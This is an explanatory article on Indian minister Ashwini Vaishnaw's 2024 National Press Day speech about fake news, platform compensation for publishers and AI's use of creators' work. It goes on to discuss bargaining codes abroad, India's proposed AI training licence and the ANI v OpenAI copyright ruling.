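# Ashwini Vaishnaw's National Press Day 2024 speech on AI, news publishers and compensation

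## What Vaishnaw said on 16 November 2024

Ashwini Vaishnaw was India's minister for information and broadcasting, electronics and information technology, and railways when he gave the keynote address for National Press Day on 16 November 2024. The Press Council of India, the country's official newspaper watchdog, holds the event each year. Vaishnaw said the media and society faced four challenges: fake news, a lack of fair payment from digital platforms to the press, algorithms that favour inflammatory content, and the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on intellectual property. A digital platform here means a search engine, social network or video site that shows users material made by others.

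Vaishnaw proposed no law, and most of his remarks about AI were questions. They carry some weight because he headed both the information ministry, which deals with newspapers and broadcasters, and the electronics and IT ministry, which looks after the law on platforms' liability. His ministries therefore dealt with both sides of the dispute between publishers and platforms. But copyright belongs to the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the commerce ministry, so another minister's officials would have to deal with the problem he raised about AI and intellectual property.

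### The Press Council and its day

National Press Day falls on the anniversary of the day the Press Council began work in 1966. The government's Press Information Bureau gives the council's history in *National Press Day 2024* (2024). A national commission on the press had proposed such a body ten years earlier, to protect press freedom and encourage ethical reporting. The council ceased to exist in 1975, during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's Congress government suspended civil liberties and censored newspapers for almost two years. Parliament passed a new Press Council Act in 1978, and the council was re-established the next year. It has a chair, usually a retired Supreme Court judge, and 28 members, including journalists, media owners and members of Parliament. People filed more than 37,000 complaints with it between 1979 and 2024.

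The council can summon the parties and demand evidence, but it can't punish anyone and its remit covers only print, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *National Press Day 2024* (2024), a briefing for civil service exam candidates. It therefore has no authority over the search engines and social networks that Vaishnaw, its guest, mostly spoke about.

The theme for 2024 was "Changing Nature of the Press", and the National Media Centre in New Delhi hosted the event. Vaishnaw, the chief guest and keynote speaker, spoke by video link, according to Adgully's *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for accountability in new media to combat fake news* (2024) and several other reports.

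### The speech in order

Vaishnaw began with a tribute to the press for its part in the struggles against British rule and the Emergency. News Arena's *Platforms must compensate media for content* (2024) quotes him as saying that history "has a tendency to repeat itself", which he gave as the reason Narendra Modi's government had decided to mark 25 June as "Constitution Murder Day". A Congress government imposed the Emergency, and Congress is now the main opposition party, so the opening was politically pointed, although the speech ended with an appeal to rise above politics.

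Vaishnaw then described India's media, citing "35,000 registered daily newspapers", thousands of news channels and a digital audience of tens of millions, according to the television channel NDTV. The ministry's summary of the speech gives the same number of newspapers but omits the word "daily". He credited investment in 4G and 5G networks with giving India the lowest mobile data prices in the world.

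He then turned to the four challenges. A post on X, embedded in NDTV's *Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Spotlights 4 Key Challenges Before Media*, lists them in the order he discussed them.

On fake news, he said that platforms do not verify what people post and asked who takes responsibility for it. He then discussed safe harbour, the rule that shields platforms from liability for their users' content. He said it dated from the 1990s, when mostly universities and research institutes had internet access, and asked whether it still made sense now that practically everyone in the cities carries a phone. He also asked whether platforms should bear more responsibility in a country as diverse as India than in the countries they came from.

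In Indian law the safe harbour is section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000. The Internet Society (2021) describes it as a clause that exempts intermediaries, the Act's word for platforms and other carriers of third-party content, as long as they comply with the Act. Suppose someone uploads a video that falsely accuses a shopkeeper of theft. The shopkeeper can sue the uploader, but he generally can't collect damages from the video site unless it has broken one of the conditions, for instance by leaving the video up after a court ordered its removal. Without the rule, a site would run a legal risk on every upload, as a newspaper does on every article it prints.

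On fair compensation, he said that audiences were moving from conventional media to platforms, that publishers still carried the cost of reporting and checking the news, and that the platforms had far more bargaining power. He concluded that conventional media ought to be suitably paid for what they produce.

Vaishnaw used "algorithmic bias" to mean the tendency of ranking systems to promote whatever provokes strong reactions, true or not, because those reactions increase engagement and therefore revenue. (Researchers more often use the phrase for software that treats one group of people worse than another.) He called the approach "irresponsible and dangerous for our society" and said the platforms must come up with solutions.

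Vaishnaw asked what happens to the intellectual property rights of people whose work goes into AI models, and whether anyone pays or even acknowledges them. He called this an ethical issue as well as an economic one.

He finished by predicting that all of this would become "more and more dominant, prominent in the coming days", as quoted in Digital Terminal's *Ashvini Vaishnaw Highlights Four Key Media Challenges On National Press Day*. He asked for an open debate across political divisions and mentioned the government's goal of a developed India ("Viksit Bharat") by 2047. He also promised that the government would not let the mistakes of the Emergency be repeated, according to News Station's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Challenges Facing Indian Media on National Press Day*.

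### Two records that don't quite match

Nobody seems to have published a full transcript. NDTV's *I&B Minister* (2024), a video report on the remarks, lasts 75 seconds. The other sources are press reports, most of them based on one of two texts.

The Press Information Bureau issued one text, the ministry's own summary, as release number 2073917. *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for accountability in digital media to combat fake news* (2024), from ANI, the news agency that sued OpenAI in 2024, reproduces it nearly whole. Adgully printed the summary under its four headings, and NDTV combined it with some quotations of its own. The other text is a report with much longer quotations, which News Arena ran on the evening of the speech and The Pioneer published the next day as *I&B minister bats for digital platforms to compensate traditional media for content* (2024). This report is probably the better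 guide to Vaishnaw's words, but a poor guide to the order of the speech because it puts the compensation argument first.

The ministry's and News Arena's versions of the AI passage have the same gist but differ in detail. In the ministry's version, Vaishnaw observes that AI models generate creative content from the "vast datasets they are trained on", and asks about the "rights and recognition of the original creators" behind the data. News Arena's version doesn't specify training, but it lists the creators. He says the work of "creators, musicians, filmmakers, writers, and authors" is "all being digested by the AI models". He then asks short questions about their rights, pay and acknowledgement, ending with one that the ministry left out: "what is the safeguard for original content creators?"

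A second discrepancy matters more because it changes what he was asking for. The ministry quotes him as saying that his questions about platforms underline "the need for a new framework that ensures accountability". At the same point, News Arena quotes him as saying "These questions need to be debated in our social context". He more or less announces a policy in the ministry's version, but only calls for debate in News Arena's.

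Some evidence suggests that News Arena's wording is closer to the speech than the ministry's. The trade site Storyboard18 ran quotations that a person or software evidently transcribed from audio, because they contain nonsense such as "we have to be extractive" where News Arena has "extra careful". These quotations are no use on their own. But despite the errors, the sentences on safe harbour follow News Arena's version rather than the ministry's, even using the same odd word, "metric", for the standard that platforms should meet. Storyboard18 only paraphrased the AI passage, so that passage can't be checked in the same way. But Digital Terminal mentions musicians, writers and filmmakers at that point, which suggests that the list was in the speech and that the ministry trimmed it.

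The ministry put the argument about newspapers and platforms under the heading "Fair Compensation for Content Creators", although every quotation on the point is about conventional media. The post on X uses "Fair compensation by platforms" instead. A reader who sees only the ministry's heading could easily mistake the newspapers' claim and the musicians' claim for a single demand.

Other reports contain slips that could mislead anyone who relied on one of them alone:

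- The state broadcaster, in News On AIR's *National Press Day* (2024), has him worried about "paid news", which in India means coverage that somebody has secretly bought. Everyone else has fake news.
- Digital Terminal moves his demand that platforms find solutions into the passage on AI. In NDTV and News Arena it belongs to algorithmic bias.
- Oberoi (2024), in *Union Minister Vaishnaw calls for greater accountability, ethical journalism*, credits him with advocating "equitable revenue-sharing models" and with stressing the need for policies on AI. Neither phrase stands inside quotation marks, and no other report has them.

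### Three uses of a news article

Much of the later argument about AI and journalism does not distinguish between three things a technology company can do with an article. A newspaper in Pune might spend a month finding out why the city cancelled a flyover contract and publish 1,500 words on it.

A search engine or social network can link to a newspaper's story, showing the headline and perhaps two lines of text. Some readers click through, and the newspaper can then show them advertisements or sell them a subscription. Others read the two lines and move on. The platform can earn advertising money either way.

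A developer can train a model on the flyover story. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large collections of text, images or sound. With text, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can write fluently. LexisNexis (2025) says the text is usually scraped from the public internet, and reports that publishers believe their contribution to the models entitles them to payment. The flyover story is a tiny part of the training text, and nobody can easily tell how much it contributed, though models do sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on.

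An AI product can also use the article to answer a question. If someone asks a chatbot why Pune cancelled the flyover, the product searches the web, finds the article, feeds its text to the model and returns a paragraph. The developer may have finished training the model a year before the article appeared, so a rule about training would not cover this use. The product may show a link, but the reader already has the answer and has little reason to click.

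Copyright applies to each of these differently. It gives authors, or the publishers they work for, the exclusive right to copy and adapt a work for a limited time. It protects the wording but not the facts. Any rival may report that the city cancelled the contract, but needs permission to reprint the 1,500 words unless a legal exception applies. A link with a short extract copies very little. Training copies the whole text, though the finished model may never show a sentence of it, and the copyright dispute is mainly about whether that copying needs permission. An answer may give, in new wording, all the facts that the newspaper spent a month gathering.

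Vaishnaw's passage on publishers was about platforms, and it fits their linking to news. He complained that conventional media's investment was losing its value because "these platforms are having a very unequal edge in terms of bargaining power", and he did not mention AI there. His passage on AI was about training. The word "digested" could cover more than that, but the ministry's mention of datasets shows that his own officials took him to mean training. He does not discuss AI products that answer questions from the news in either record.

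Vaishnaw also did not apply the AI passage to newspapers. Speaking to an audience of press people, he named musicians, filmmakers, writers and authors, but not journalists. Because reporters are writers, a publisher's lawyer could fairly argue that the list covers newsrooms.

He joined the two arguments later. When BestMediaInfo (2026) asked him about AI platforms and news at an AI summit in India in February 2026, he replied that there should be "a fair distribution of the revenue" that conventional media's efforts produce. The Logical Indian reported that the government was by then discussing with large technology platforms how to share revenue when AI systems use journalism. People who cite the 2024 speech as a demand that AI companies pay newspapers are attributing his 2026 position to it.

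### What he left out

Vaishnaw's firmest language was about platforms. He said conventional media "must be suitably compensated" and platforms "must come out with solutions" for their algorithms. (The ministry's text has the softer "needs to be" in the first quotation.) No account of the speech mentions a bill, a rate of payment, a deadline or a company by name. He didn't say how to calculate the compensation, or whether the state would step in if platforms declined to pay. Either a statute or a round of private deals would fit what he said. On AI he mostly asked questions, although Digital Terminal reports that he also said society "must urgently address" the position of creators.

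He was more definite in Parliament eleven days later. Answering a question in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, he spoke of an urgent need to strengthen the existing laws on social media and streaming services, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Union Minister of Information and Broadcasting highlights the need to strengthen existing laws* (2024). His answer covered the platforms, but he was not yet talking about a bill. At the Press Council's event in November 2026, he was still asking whether the platforms' own community guidelines were enough to deal with misinformation and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Journalists must balance freedom of expression with responsibility, embrace tech changes* (2026).

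## Should platforms pay publishers for news?

Vaishnaw's three premises (the cost of reporting, the audience's move to platforms and the platforms' greater bargaining power) are factual. His conclusion that publishers should be paid is a judgment of fairness, and it doesn't follow from those premises alone. Refrigerator makers, for example, took customers from ice sellers and owed them nothing. Vaishnaw needs one more premise. It could be that platforms make money from publishers' work and pay less than it is worth to them, or that a country needs reporters and the companies that now collect the advertising money should help fund them. A platform that carries no news would owe nothing under the first premise but might owe something under the second.

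### How well the premises hold up

Few people dispute that the press has lost much of its income. *Failing to Save the Press*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, cites estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell by 75% between 2008 and 2020. In Western Europe, newspaper advertising revenue fell from about $27 billion in 2000 to $9 billion in 2021. India's newspapers may have fared differently.

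The essay also explains why publishers have less bargaining power than platforms. News as a whole brings people to search engines and social networks, but a platform can easily replace any one publisher. If the Pune newspaper with the flyover story withdrew from a search engine, users could be shown a rival's version and few would notice. The newspaper would lose many of its readers, so it can't credibly threaten to leave. When Germany gave publishers a right to charge for extracts, most of them let Google use the extracts for free, because Google would otherwise have dropped them from Google News. Spain made payment compulsory, and Google closed Google News there.

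Publishers have a little more power when they act together. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, delayed new commercial terms by a month after publishers jointly protested its use of their content.

But *Failing to Save the Press* mainly blames the collapse on the platforms' dominance of digital advertising, and on algorithms that favour outrage, short videos and influencers over reporting. It denies that unpaid headlines and extracts caused it. If that is right, a charge for links compensates publishers for something that did them little harm. This criticism does less to weaken the case for a contribution to journalism, which doesn't depend on links having harmed publishers.

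### An old demand and an unfinished case

The government had taken this position well before the speech. In January 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, told a conference of the Digital News Publishers Association (DNPA), which represents the digital arms of large Indian media companies, that there was a "deeply inbuilt imbalance" between making content and earning money from it. Apurva Chandra, the top civil servant in the broadcasting ministry, said in a message to the same event that publishers should get a fair share of the platforms' revenue. NDTV's *Indian News Publishers Need To Be Paid For Content* (2023) reports that Chandrasekhar thought a planned Digital India Act could solve the problem much as Australia had, which was more specific than what Vaishnaw said almost two years later.

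DNPA, the Indian Newspaper Society and the News Broadcasters & Digital Association had also each complained about Google to the Competition Commission of India. The commission combined the three cases because they were so similar, according to Indian Printer and Publisher's *News media needs a fair deal for content*. To win, the publishers have to show that Google abused a dominant position, and a win would not by itself set a price for news.

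By November 2024 the regulator had begun to investigate but had not published a full report. No finding seems to have appeared since. Indian law now lets a company under investigation try to end the case by offering to change its conduct. Prokerala's *CCI notifies new rules for commitment applications in antitrust cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator was considering one such offer from Google, but it concerned gambling-style gaming apps, not news.

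### Who welcomed the speech

DNPA responded on 19 November 2024, three days after the speech. It complained of a "take it or leave it" attitude that left publishers little room to negotiate, and asked for enforceable rules on revenue sharing, according to Storyboard18's *DNPA hails I&B Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's stand on Big Tech platforms* (2024). DNPA's secretary general, Sujata Gupta, wanted the government to act "promptly and decisively".

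The association also raised the issue of AI products, which Vaishnaw had not connected with newspapers. It said that ChatGPT and Gemini, OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, were becoming "surrogate news sources" with a Western view of India. It argued that they also defeated the purpose of India's limits on foreign investment in news media, since foreign companies can use chatbots to give Indians the news without owning an Indian newspaper. Compensation wouldn't settle the complaint about a Western view, because the companies could pay every DNPA member without changing their chatbots' slant. BestMediaInfo's *DNPA urges govt to set guidelines for fair compensation from big tech* reports that DNPA wanted the guidelines to regulate AI's influence on the news as well.

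Aruna Sharma, a former top civil servant in the IT ministry, went further than the minister in a television debate after the speech, calling for a mandatory bargaining code, a law that obliges large platforms to negotiate payment with publishers. She wanted the government to oversee the deals even if it did not interfere in them. N. A. Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer who specialises in cyber law, argued in the debate for parity between countries, since the same companies operate in all of them. Indian Printer and Publisher, which reported both comments, wasn't sure that Vaishnaw had meant Big Tech.

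Neither Google nor Meta seems to have answered the speech in public, and critics are hard to find in the Indian coverage. Ownership may be part of the reason. NDTV, a source for much of what Vaishnaw said, belongs to DNPA. So does Network18, another large broadcaster, according to Newslaundry's *SC issues notice as legacy media warns of 'pre-censorship'* (2026). The Hitavada's *Newsrooms will shut down if journalists made to seek prior nod* (2026) reports that the association's 21 publishers include companies owned by the Ambani and Adani groups, two of India's biggest conglomerates. The quotations are probably still accurate, but these outlets had little reason to look for objections. The owners' wealth doesn't refute the bargaining-power argument, since their websites can depend on Google for readers as much as any other publisher's.

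### How a bargaining code works

The details differ between countries, but *Failing to Save the Press* finds four common elements:

1. The platform must negotiate with news publishers over payment for the news it shows.
2. It must give them the information they need to work out what that news is worth to it.
3. Publishers may bargain as a group, which competition law might otherwise treat as a cartel.
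4. If the talks fail, an arbitrator decides.

Australia and Canada both chose final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. Suppose the Pune newspaper asks a search engine for 10 million rupees a year, the search engine offers 1 million, and the arbitrator thinks 4 million would be fair. The search engine's offer is closer, so the newspaper gets 1 million. If the newspaper had asked for 6 million, it would have won that amount. Each side therefore has a reason to name a moderate figure, and to settle before the arbitrator decides.

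The codes also favour the publishers. Both countries tell the arbitrator to reject an offer that is highly likely to seriously harm the supply of news. A bill proposed in the United States would consider how many journalists a publisher employs but ignore the value of the readers a platform sends to the publisher. *Failing to Save the Press* concludes that such codes make platforms subsidise reporting, probably by far more than they gain from it. Yet the codes charge only platforms that show news, so a platform can avoid paying by dropping it.

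### Australia tries twice

Australia passed its code in 2021. Google and Facebook then paid news organisations more than A$200 million a year between them, according to estimates in Indian Printer and Publisher. Rod Sims, who had chaired the Australian competition regulator, told a DNPA event that India could copy the model.

Then Meta realised that it could avoid paying by not carrying news. On 20 August 2026 Australia's parliament passed a second law, the News Bargaining Incentive, to close that gap (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). The law puts a 2.5% levy on the Australian advertising revenue of large search and social media companies, whether or not they carry news. The levy applies above A$250 million of such revenue, and currently covers Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn.

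A platform can reduce the levy to zero by making deals with at least eight news businesses. The levy falls by A$1.50 for each dollar the platform pays a large publisher and by A$2 for each dollar it pays a small or medium-sized one. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy.

A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe a levy of A$25 million. It could eliminate the levy by signing about A$16.7 million in deals with large publishers, or A$12.5 million in deals with small ones, so it would save money by negotiating. If it refuses, the government collects the levy and passes the proceeds to Australian news outlets, according to SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms* (2026).

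It is too early to know how much the law will raise. Because the law treats payment as a contribution to journalism, platforms can't avoid paying by blocking news.

### Canada loses news on Facebook

Canada copied the first Australian law in its Online News Act of 2023. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption.

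Parliament's budget officer had forecast C$329.2 million a year. About half of Google's C$100 million was money it was already spending, and some experts put the new money at only C$25 million after Meta's departure, according to the Internet Society's *Case Study* (2024). Some small publishers said their traffic fell by as much as 80%. During the 2023 wildfires, people in remote northern communities who relied on Facebook couldn't use it to share news reports about the fires. Meta's departure is undisputed, but the Internet Society campaigns against charges on links, so it had a strong incentive to choose the worst cases.

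Meta was still blocking news in November 2026. By then the law had become part of Canada's trade talks with the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) describes a proposal under which Meta would restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and receive an exemption from the law. Politico first reported the proposal, citing an unnamed official. The talks collapsed in August, and the minister responsible wouldn't discuss the proposal. Meta's head of public policy in Canada nevertheless called the return of news "very likely" (Shankar, *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada*, 2026).

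Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from a Canadian union to the minister, says that any deal with Meta worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards, and that 142 local news outlets have closed in Canada in five years. Because the count starts before the law did, it doesn't show that the law caused the closures, but it does show that Google's money hasn't stopped them.

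The Canadian media blogger howardalaw (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, supports the law but thinks it is quickly becoming outdated. It makes platforms pay for links, but Google is replacing links with AI answers. When Google's agreement expires in 2029, the company may have a good argument that it hardly uses links any more. A parliamentary committee has asked the government to uphold the act and consider updating it for AI. Australia's newer law doesn't cover AI platforms either, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) points out.

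### Objections and replies

Links bring publishers readers, so it is odd to charge platforms for providing them. A restaurant doesn't usually bill the taxi drivers who bring its customers. The traffic Canadian publishers lost shows how much links are worth to them. Supporters of payment can reply that many people never click. European Commission staff found that nearly half of EU consumers read news extracts on platforms without going on to the newspaper's page. Since links can both send readers to publishers and keep them on the platform, a fair price for links might be quite low.

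This is a serious problem for proposals to make platforms pay for using news, but a much smaller one for a levy on advertising. Even the Internet Society suggests that platforms could support journalism through media funds that aren't tied to links.

Another worry is that big publishers will take most of the money. The Australian government tried to limit any one outlet to 17% of a platform's levy payment, down from 25%. Nine and News Corp, two of the country's largest media companies, protested that this undervalued the businesses with the most journalists, and the government restored the 25% limit within about a week. But the same law has a grants programme for the smallest publishers and gives extra weight to regional journalists and small outlets when it distributes the levy, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). An Indian law could do the same, though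 DNPA's members would be well placed to lobby against it.

Payment laws may also make the press depend on the government. Ministers can exempt a platform, as Canada's did with Google, or give up the payments in a trade deal. An editor whose newspaper relied on that money might hesitate before criticizing those ministers. Sharma proposed oversight without interference, and an independent arbitrator would help. So far, DNPA seems willing to oppose the government. In October 2026 it challenged the government's data protection law in the Supreme Court, arguing that newsrooms would shut down if journalists needed people's permission to publish information about them. But its members don't yet receive money under a payment law, so the case is weak evidence of how they would behave if they did.

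### From a request to a warning

Vaishnaw returned to the subject at DNPA's conference in February 2025, where he asked the industry to prepare "clear policy recommendations" on fair compensation and other issues. This gave publishers a chance to influence policy, but left them to draft the proposals. Sanjay Jaju, who had succeeded Chandra at the broadcasting ministry, spoke more bluntly of a "stark imbalance in revenue sharing", according to Newslaundry's *Should discuss how media can get fair compensation* (2025).

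A year later, on 26 February 2026, Vaishnaw told the same conference that platforms should share revenue voluntarily, and pointed out that other countries had passed laws requiring it. He also widened the list of people to be paid. Indian Printer and Publisher's *Minister to social media companies* (2026) mentions independent creators in remote regions, professors and researchers as well as newsrooms. An Australian-style bargaining code would not help most of them.

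Reports differ on how firmly Vaishnaw threatened a law. Indian Printer and Publisher says he warned that the government was ready to consider legal measures if needed. The news site Onmanorama, whose group's digital chief executive chairs DNPA, calls the warning "implicit". Neither quotes his words, so it is safer to treat the warning as implicit.

No bill on payment for news seems to have followed by early December 2026, almost four years after Chandrasekhar said the Digital India Act might deal with it.

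## Should AI developers pay for the work they train on?

Vaishnaw treated creators' pay and acknowledgement as an ethical issue as well as an economic one. A developer might owe creators payment in fairness even if no law requires it, and a court can find training lawful without deciding whether it is fair.

The simplest moral argument for payment is that models can't write without learning from people's writing, and developers sell the result. A committee set up by DPIIT, the department responsible for copyright, argued in its working paper *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) that if developers never pay, fewer people will be able to afford to make new work, and later models will have to learn from the output of earlier ones. The committee also argued that some of the revenue should go to Indian creators because India is OpenAI's second-largest market, according to the company's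 chief executive.

Defenders of training compare a model to a novelist who learned her craft from library books and doesn't owe their authors a share of her royalties. They say the model also learns patterns and doesn't keep the books. The comparison is imperfect because the novelist didn't copy millions of books or write for millions of customers at once. Some economists add that payment would be a windfall. The Pune newspaper investigated the cancelled flyover to sell newspapers and would have done so without any money from AI. That is a good argument about existing articles, but a weaker one about future articles if AI products take away the readers who would have paid for them.

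### What the government had told Parliament

On 9 February 2024, nine months before the speech, junior commerce minister Som Parkash told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that he saw no need for a separate category of rights for AI and related innovations. A parliamentary committee had recommended one, according to SpicyIP's *Union Minister of State for Commerce and Industry Clarifies Current IPR Regime* (2024). Rediff's *No Plans for Separate IPRs for AI-Generated Content* reports that Parkash said the Copyright Act already required users of generative AI to get permission before using works commercially, and that owners had to enforce their own rights.

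The government's full statement, quoted in Copyright Agency's *Indian government says copyright framework fit for purpose for AI* (2024), requires permission only "if such use is not covered under the fair dealing exceptions", a condition that Rediff's report omits. The Act's fair dealing exceptions allow some uses without consent, and the legal dispute is largely about whether they cover training. The government had therefore told creators that they had rights and could sue, but not whether they would win.

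ANI sued OpenAI, and the case first came before the Delhi High Court on 19 November 2024, three days after the speech. DPIIT formed its committee in April 2025. No source shows that the speech prompted the lawsuit or the committee.

### One licence for everything

In the committee's consultations with both industries, most technology companies wanted a blanket exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, so that they could train without permission or payment. The content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing, in which each owner can negotiate a price or refuse. The committee's majority chose a mandatory blanket licence, a single permission covering all works.

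Under this proposal, a developer could train on any copyrighted work it had lawful access to, and the owner couldn't refuse. The developer would presumably still need a subscription to get behind a newspaper's paywall. In return for the right to train, it would pay a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted material. A committee appointed by the government would set the percentage, and courts could review it. According to LexisNexis, Himani Pande, a senior DPIIT official, said developers would pay only once they commercialised their models. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes the royalty obligations as retrospective, which would matter to companies that have already trained on Indian work.

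Rightsholders would create a non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), which the government would designate to collect the money. Its members would be copyright societies and similar organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or text. Each organisation would pay its own members and non-members who had registered their works.

The figures in this example are invented. A developer earns 10 billion rupees a year from a chatbot, and the rate is 2%, so it pays CRCAT 200 million rupees. CRCAT gives 40% of that, or 80 million rupees, to the organisation for written works. If owners have registered 4 million written works and the organisation pays the same amount for each, every work earns 20 rupees, whether it is the Pune newspaper's month-long flyover investigation, a rewritten press release or a novel. The newspaper has registered 50,000 articles,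 so it receives 1 million rupees.

The organisation could instead pay by length or by some measure of value, but an article's contribution to a model is hard to measure. Even dividing the money between music, film and text depends on knowing what developers used. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation discusses this division and developers' disclosure obligations under one heading in its comments on the proposal.

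The proposal also does little about acknowledgement, which Vaishnaw had raised along with compensation. The committee lists fair compensation among its aims but not credit, although the Indian Broadcasting and Digital Foundation, an industry body, had asked for both.

### Why creators couldn't refuse

Nasscom, the technology industry body, had a member on the committee and dissented in August 2025. It proposed allowing text and data mining for commercial and non-commercial purposes if the developer had lawful access to the material. Owners of freely available web pages could opt out with a machine-readable notice, and owners of other material could do so by contract. Nasscom argued that training is "incidental, non-expressive and computational", so it doesn't do what copyright exists to prevent.

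The proposals differ on consent as well as money:

| Approach | Can the owner refuse? | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing | Yes | Yes, at a negotiated price |
| Nasscom's proposal | Yes, by notice or contract | Only if the owner opts out and then sells a licence |
| Singapore's exception | No | No, apart from any cost of lawful access |
| DPIIT's blanket licence | No | Yes, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee |

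The committee replied that an opt-out would mainly help large companies. Small creators may not know that they can opt out, and can't easily check whether a developer has respected their choice. Once someone has copied a work and removed the information identifying it, an opt-out notice no longer protects it. Checking compliance would require developers to disclose their training data in full, which the committee thought could be too burdensome. It also worried that if many creators opted out, models would be trained on a narrower range of data and perform worse.

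Most of the committee's objections to opt-outs are reasons to pay creators who don't opt out, but not to stop a publisher that understands the system from opting out. A law could combine a royalty with an opt-out, and the main objection to that would be the worry about narrower training data. The committee's case against voluntary licensing is stronger, because a start-up can't negotiate with every newspaper and songwriter in India.

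Publishers had reason to dislike the proposal too. ANI told the committee that AI developers were already signing deals with foreign news organisations, such as the Financial Times and the Associated Press, and that Indian creators shouldn't miss out. DNPA has intervened in court to support ANI's case that OpenAI needed permission. The blanket licence would guarantee DNPA's members some money but take away their right to refuse, and therefore most of their bargaining power. It would probably suit small publishers better, since few developers would bother to negotiate with them.

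Some committee members also had roles in the court case. Ameet Datta was among the lawyers representing DNPA and the Indian Music Industry, and the judge appointed Adarsh Ramanujan as one of two independent advisers.

*One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the working paper, contrasts the paper with Parkash's February 2024 answer. At that time, the government was sure that existing law was adequate and told owners to enforce their own rights. Less than two years later, its committee proposed removing their right to refuse.

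### What ANI claimed

The committee didn't decide whether training already infringes copyright. It thought waiting for the courts would take too long. Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* adds that fair dealing is only a defence, which a court must assess case by case, so developers can't rely on it when they plan.

ANI claimed that OpenAI had copied and stored ANI's articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT reproduced ANI's work in its answers, according to Justice Amit Bansal's judgment, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. Versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026). ANI also complained that ChatGPT had damaged ANI's reputation by attributing false information to it, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*.

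ANI asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from using its content until the court had decided the case. Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. To get the injunction, ANI had to show that it had a prima facie case (one that looked good on a provisional view), that refusal would cause it irreparable injury, and that this injury outweighed the harm an injunction would do to others.

OpenAI had argued that the case didn't belong in India because its servers are abroad. Bansal rejected this, finding that the court could hear the suit because ANI has its main office in Delhi and OpenAI sells its services to Indians. Bhalla and Singhal explain in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms* that a clause in ChatGPT's terms of use sending disputes to San Francisco made no difference. It was harder to decide whether Indian copyright law covered the training itself. According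 to the law firm AZB & Partners (2026), Bansal held that it did because the process began with access to ANI's articles from India and the foreign server was merely the "terminal step".

### Is training fair dealing?

The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, including by storing it electronically. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, Bansal held that OpenAI's temporary storage of ANI's articles fell within that right. OpenAI therefore needed an exception.

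It relied on section 52(1)(a), which permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research", for criticism or review, and for reporting current events. A defendant must show that its purpose is on that list, and then that its use was fair.

ANI said that a company training a commercial product couldn't qualify. Bansal replied that the section doesn't require the use to be non-commercial. The wording supports him, because India's exception for research, unlike Britain's, isn't expressly limited to non-commercial purposes. He also held that "personal" may refer only to individuals but "private" can include a company, and that research can include machine learning.

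His reading of "private" is more open to doubt. If copying inside a company counts as private use, much business copying would pass this part of the test, and the list of permitted purposes would exclude very little. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on whether the use was fair.

To assess fairness, Bansal asked whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether the use harmed ANI by competing with it, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. He answered all three questions in OpenAI's favour. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that he found no economic harm because the two companies work in different sectors, and that he cited the benefits of language models for education, research and accessibility.

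The finding on competition may not apply to every publisher. ANI is a news agency and sells much of its work to other news organisations, while the Pune newspaper needs people to visit its website. A chatbot that tells readers why the city cancelled the flyover competes more directly with the newspaper than with ANI. ANI could still lose a licence fee, since OpenAI has a deal with the Associated Press, another news agency.

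### ANI's weak evidence on outputs

ChatGPT might reproduce an article it memorised in training or one it finds by searching the web. According to The Decoder, ANI's sample articles were published after OpenAI had trained the models, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The samples could therefore only show what ChatGPT did with articles it found by searching.

According to Kaushik's *Training ChatGPT on Copyrighted Works Prima Facie Protected Under Indian Copyright Act*, Bansal found that those answers weren't substantially similar to ANI's articles. Copyright doesn't cover facts, so publishers will have trouble winning lawsuits over chatbots that reword the news.

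A court might rule differently on memorisation if it had better evidence. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised and reproduced in recognisable form.

### The harm on each side, and the DPIIT paper

Bansal also thought that an injunction would do more harm than good, because it would affect millions of Indian users of ChatGPT, many of whom don't pay for it, and hold back language models under development in India. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, he wrote that building a model would be "economically unviable" if training required "licenses from multiple sources".

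Thyagarajan notes that this reasoning differs from the DPIIT committee's. The committee wanted developers to pay for training, and Bansal provisionally held that the law lets OpenAI train on ANI's articles for free. But his point about multiple licences doesn't count against the committee's proposal, which would require only one licence. And because he was interpreting the present law while the committee was recommending a new one, Parliament could accept his interpretation and still decide that developers should pay.

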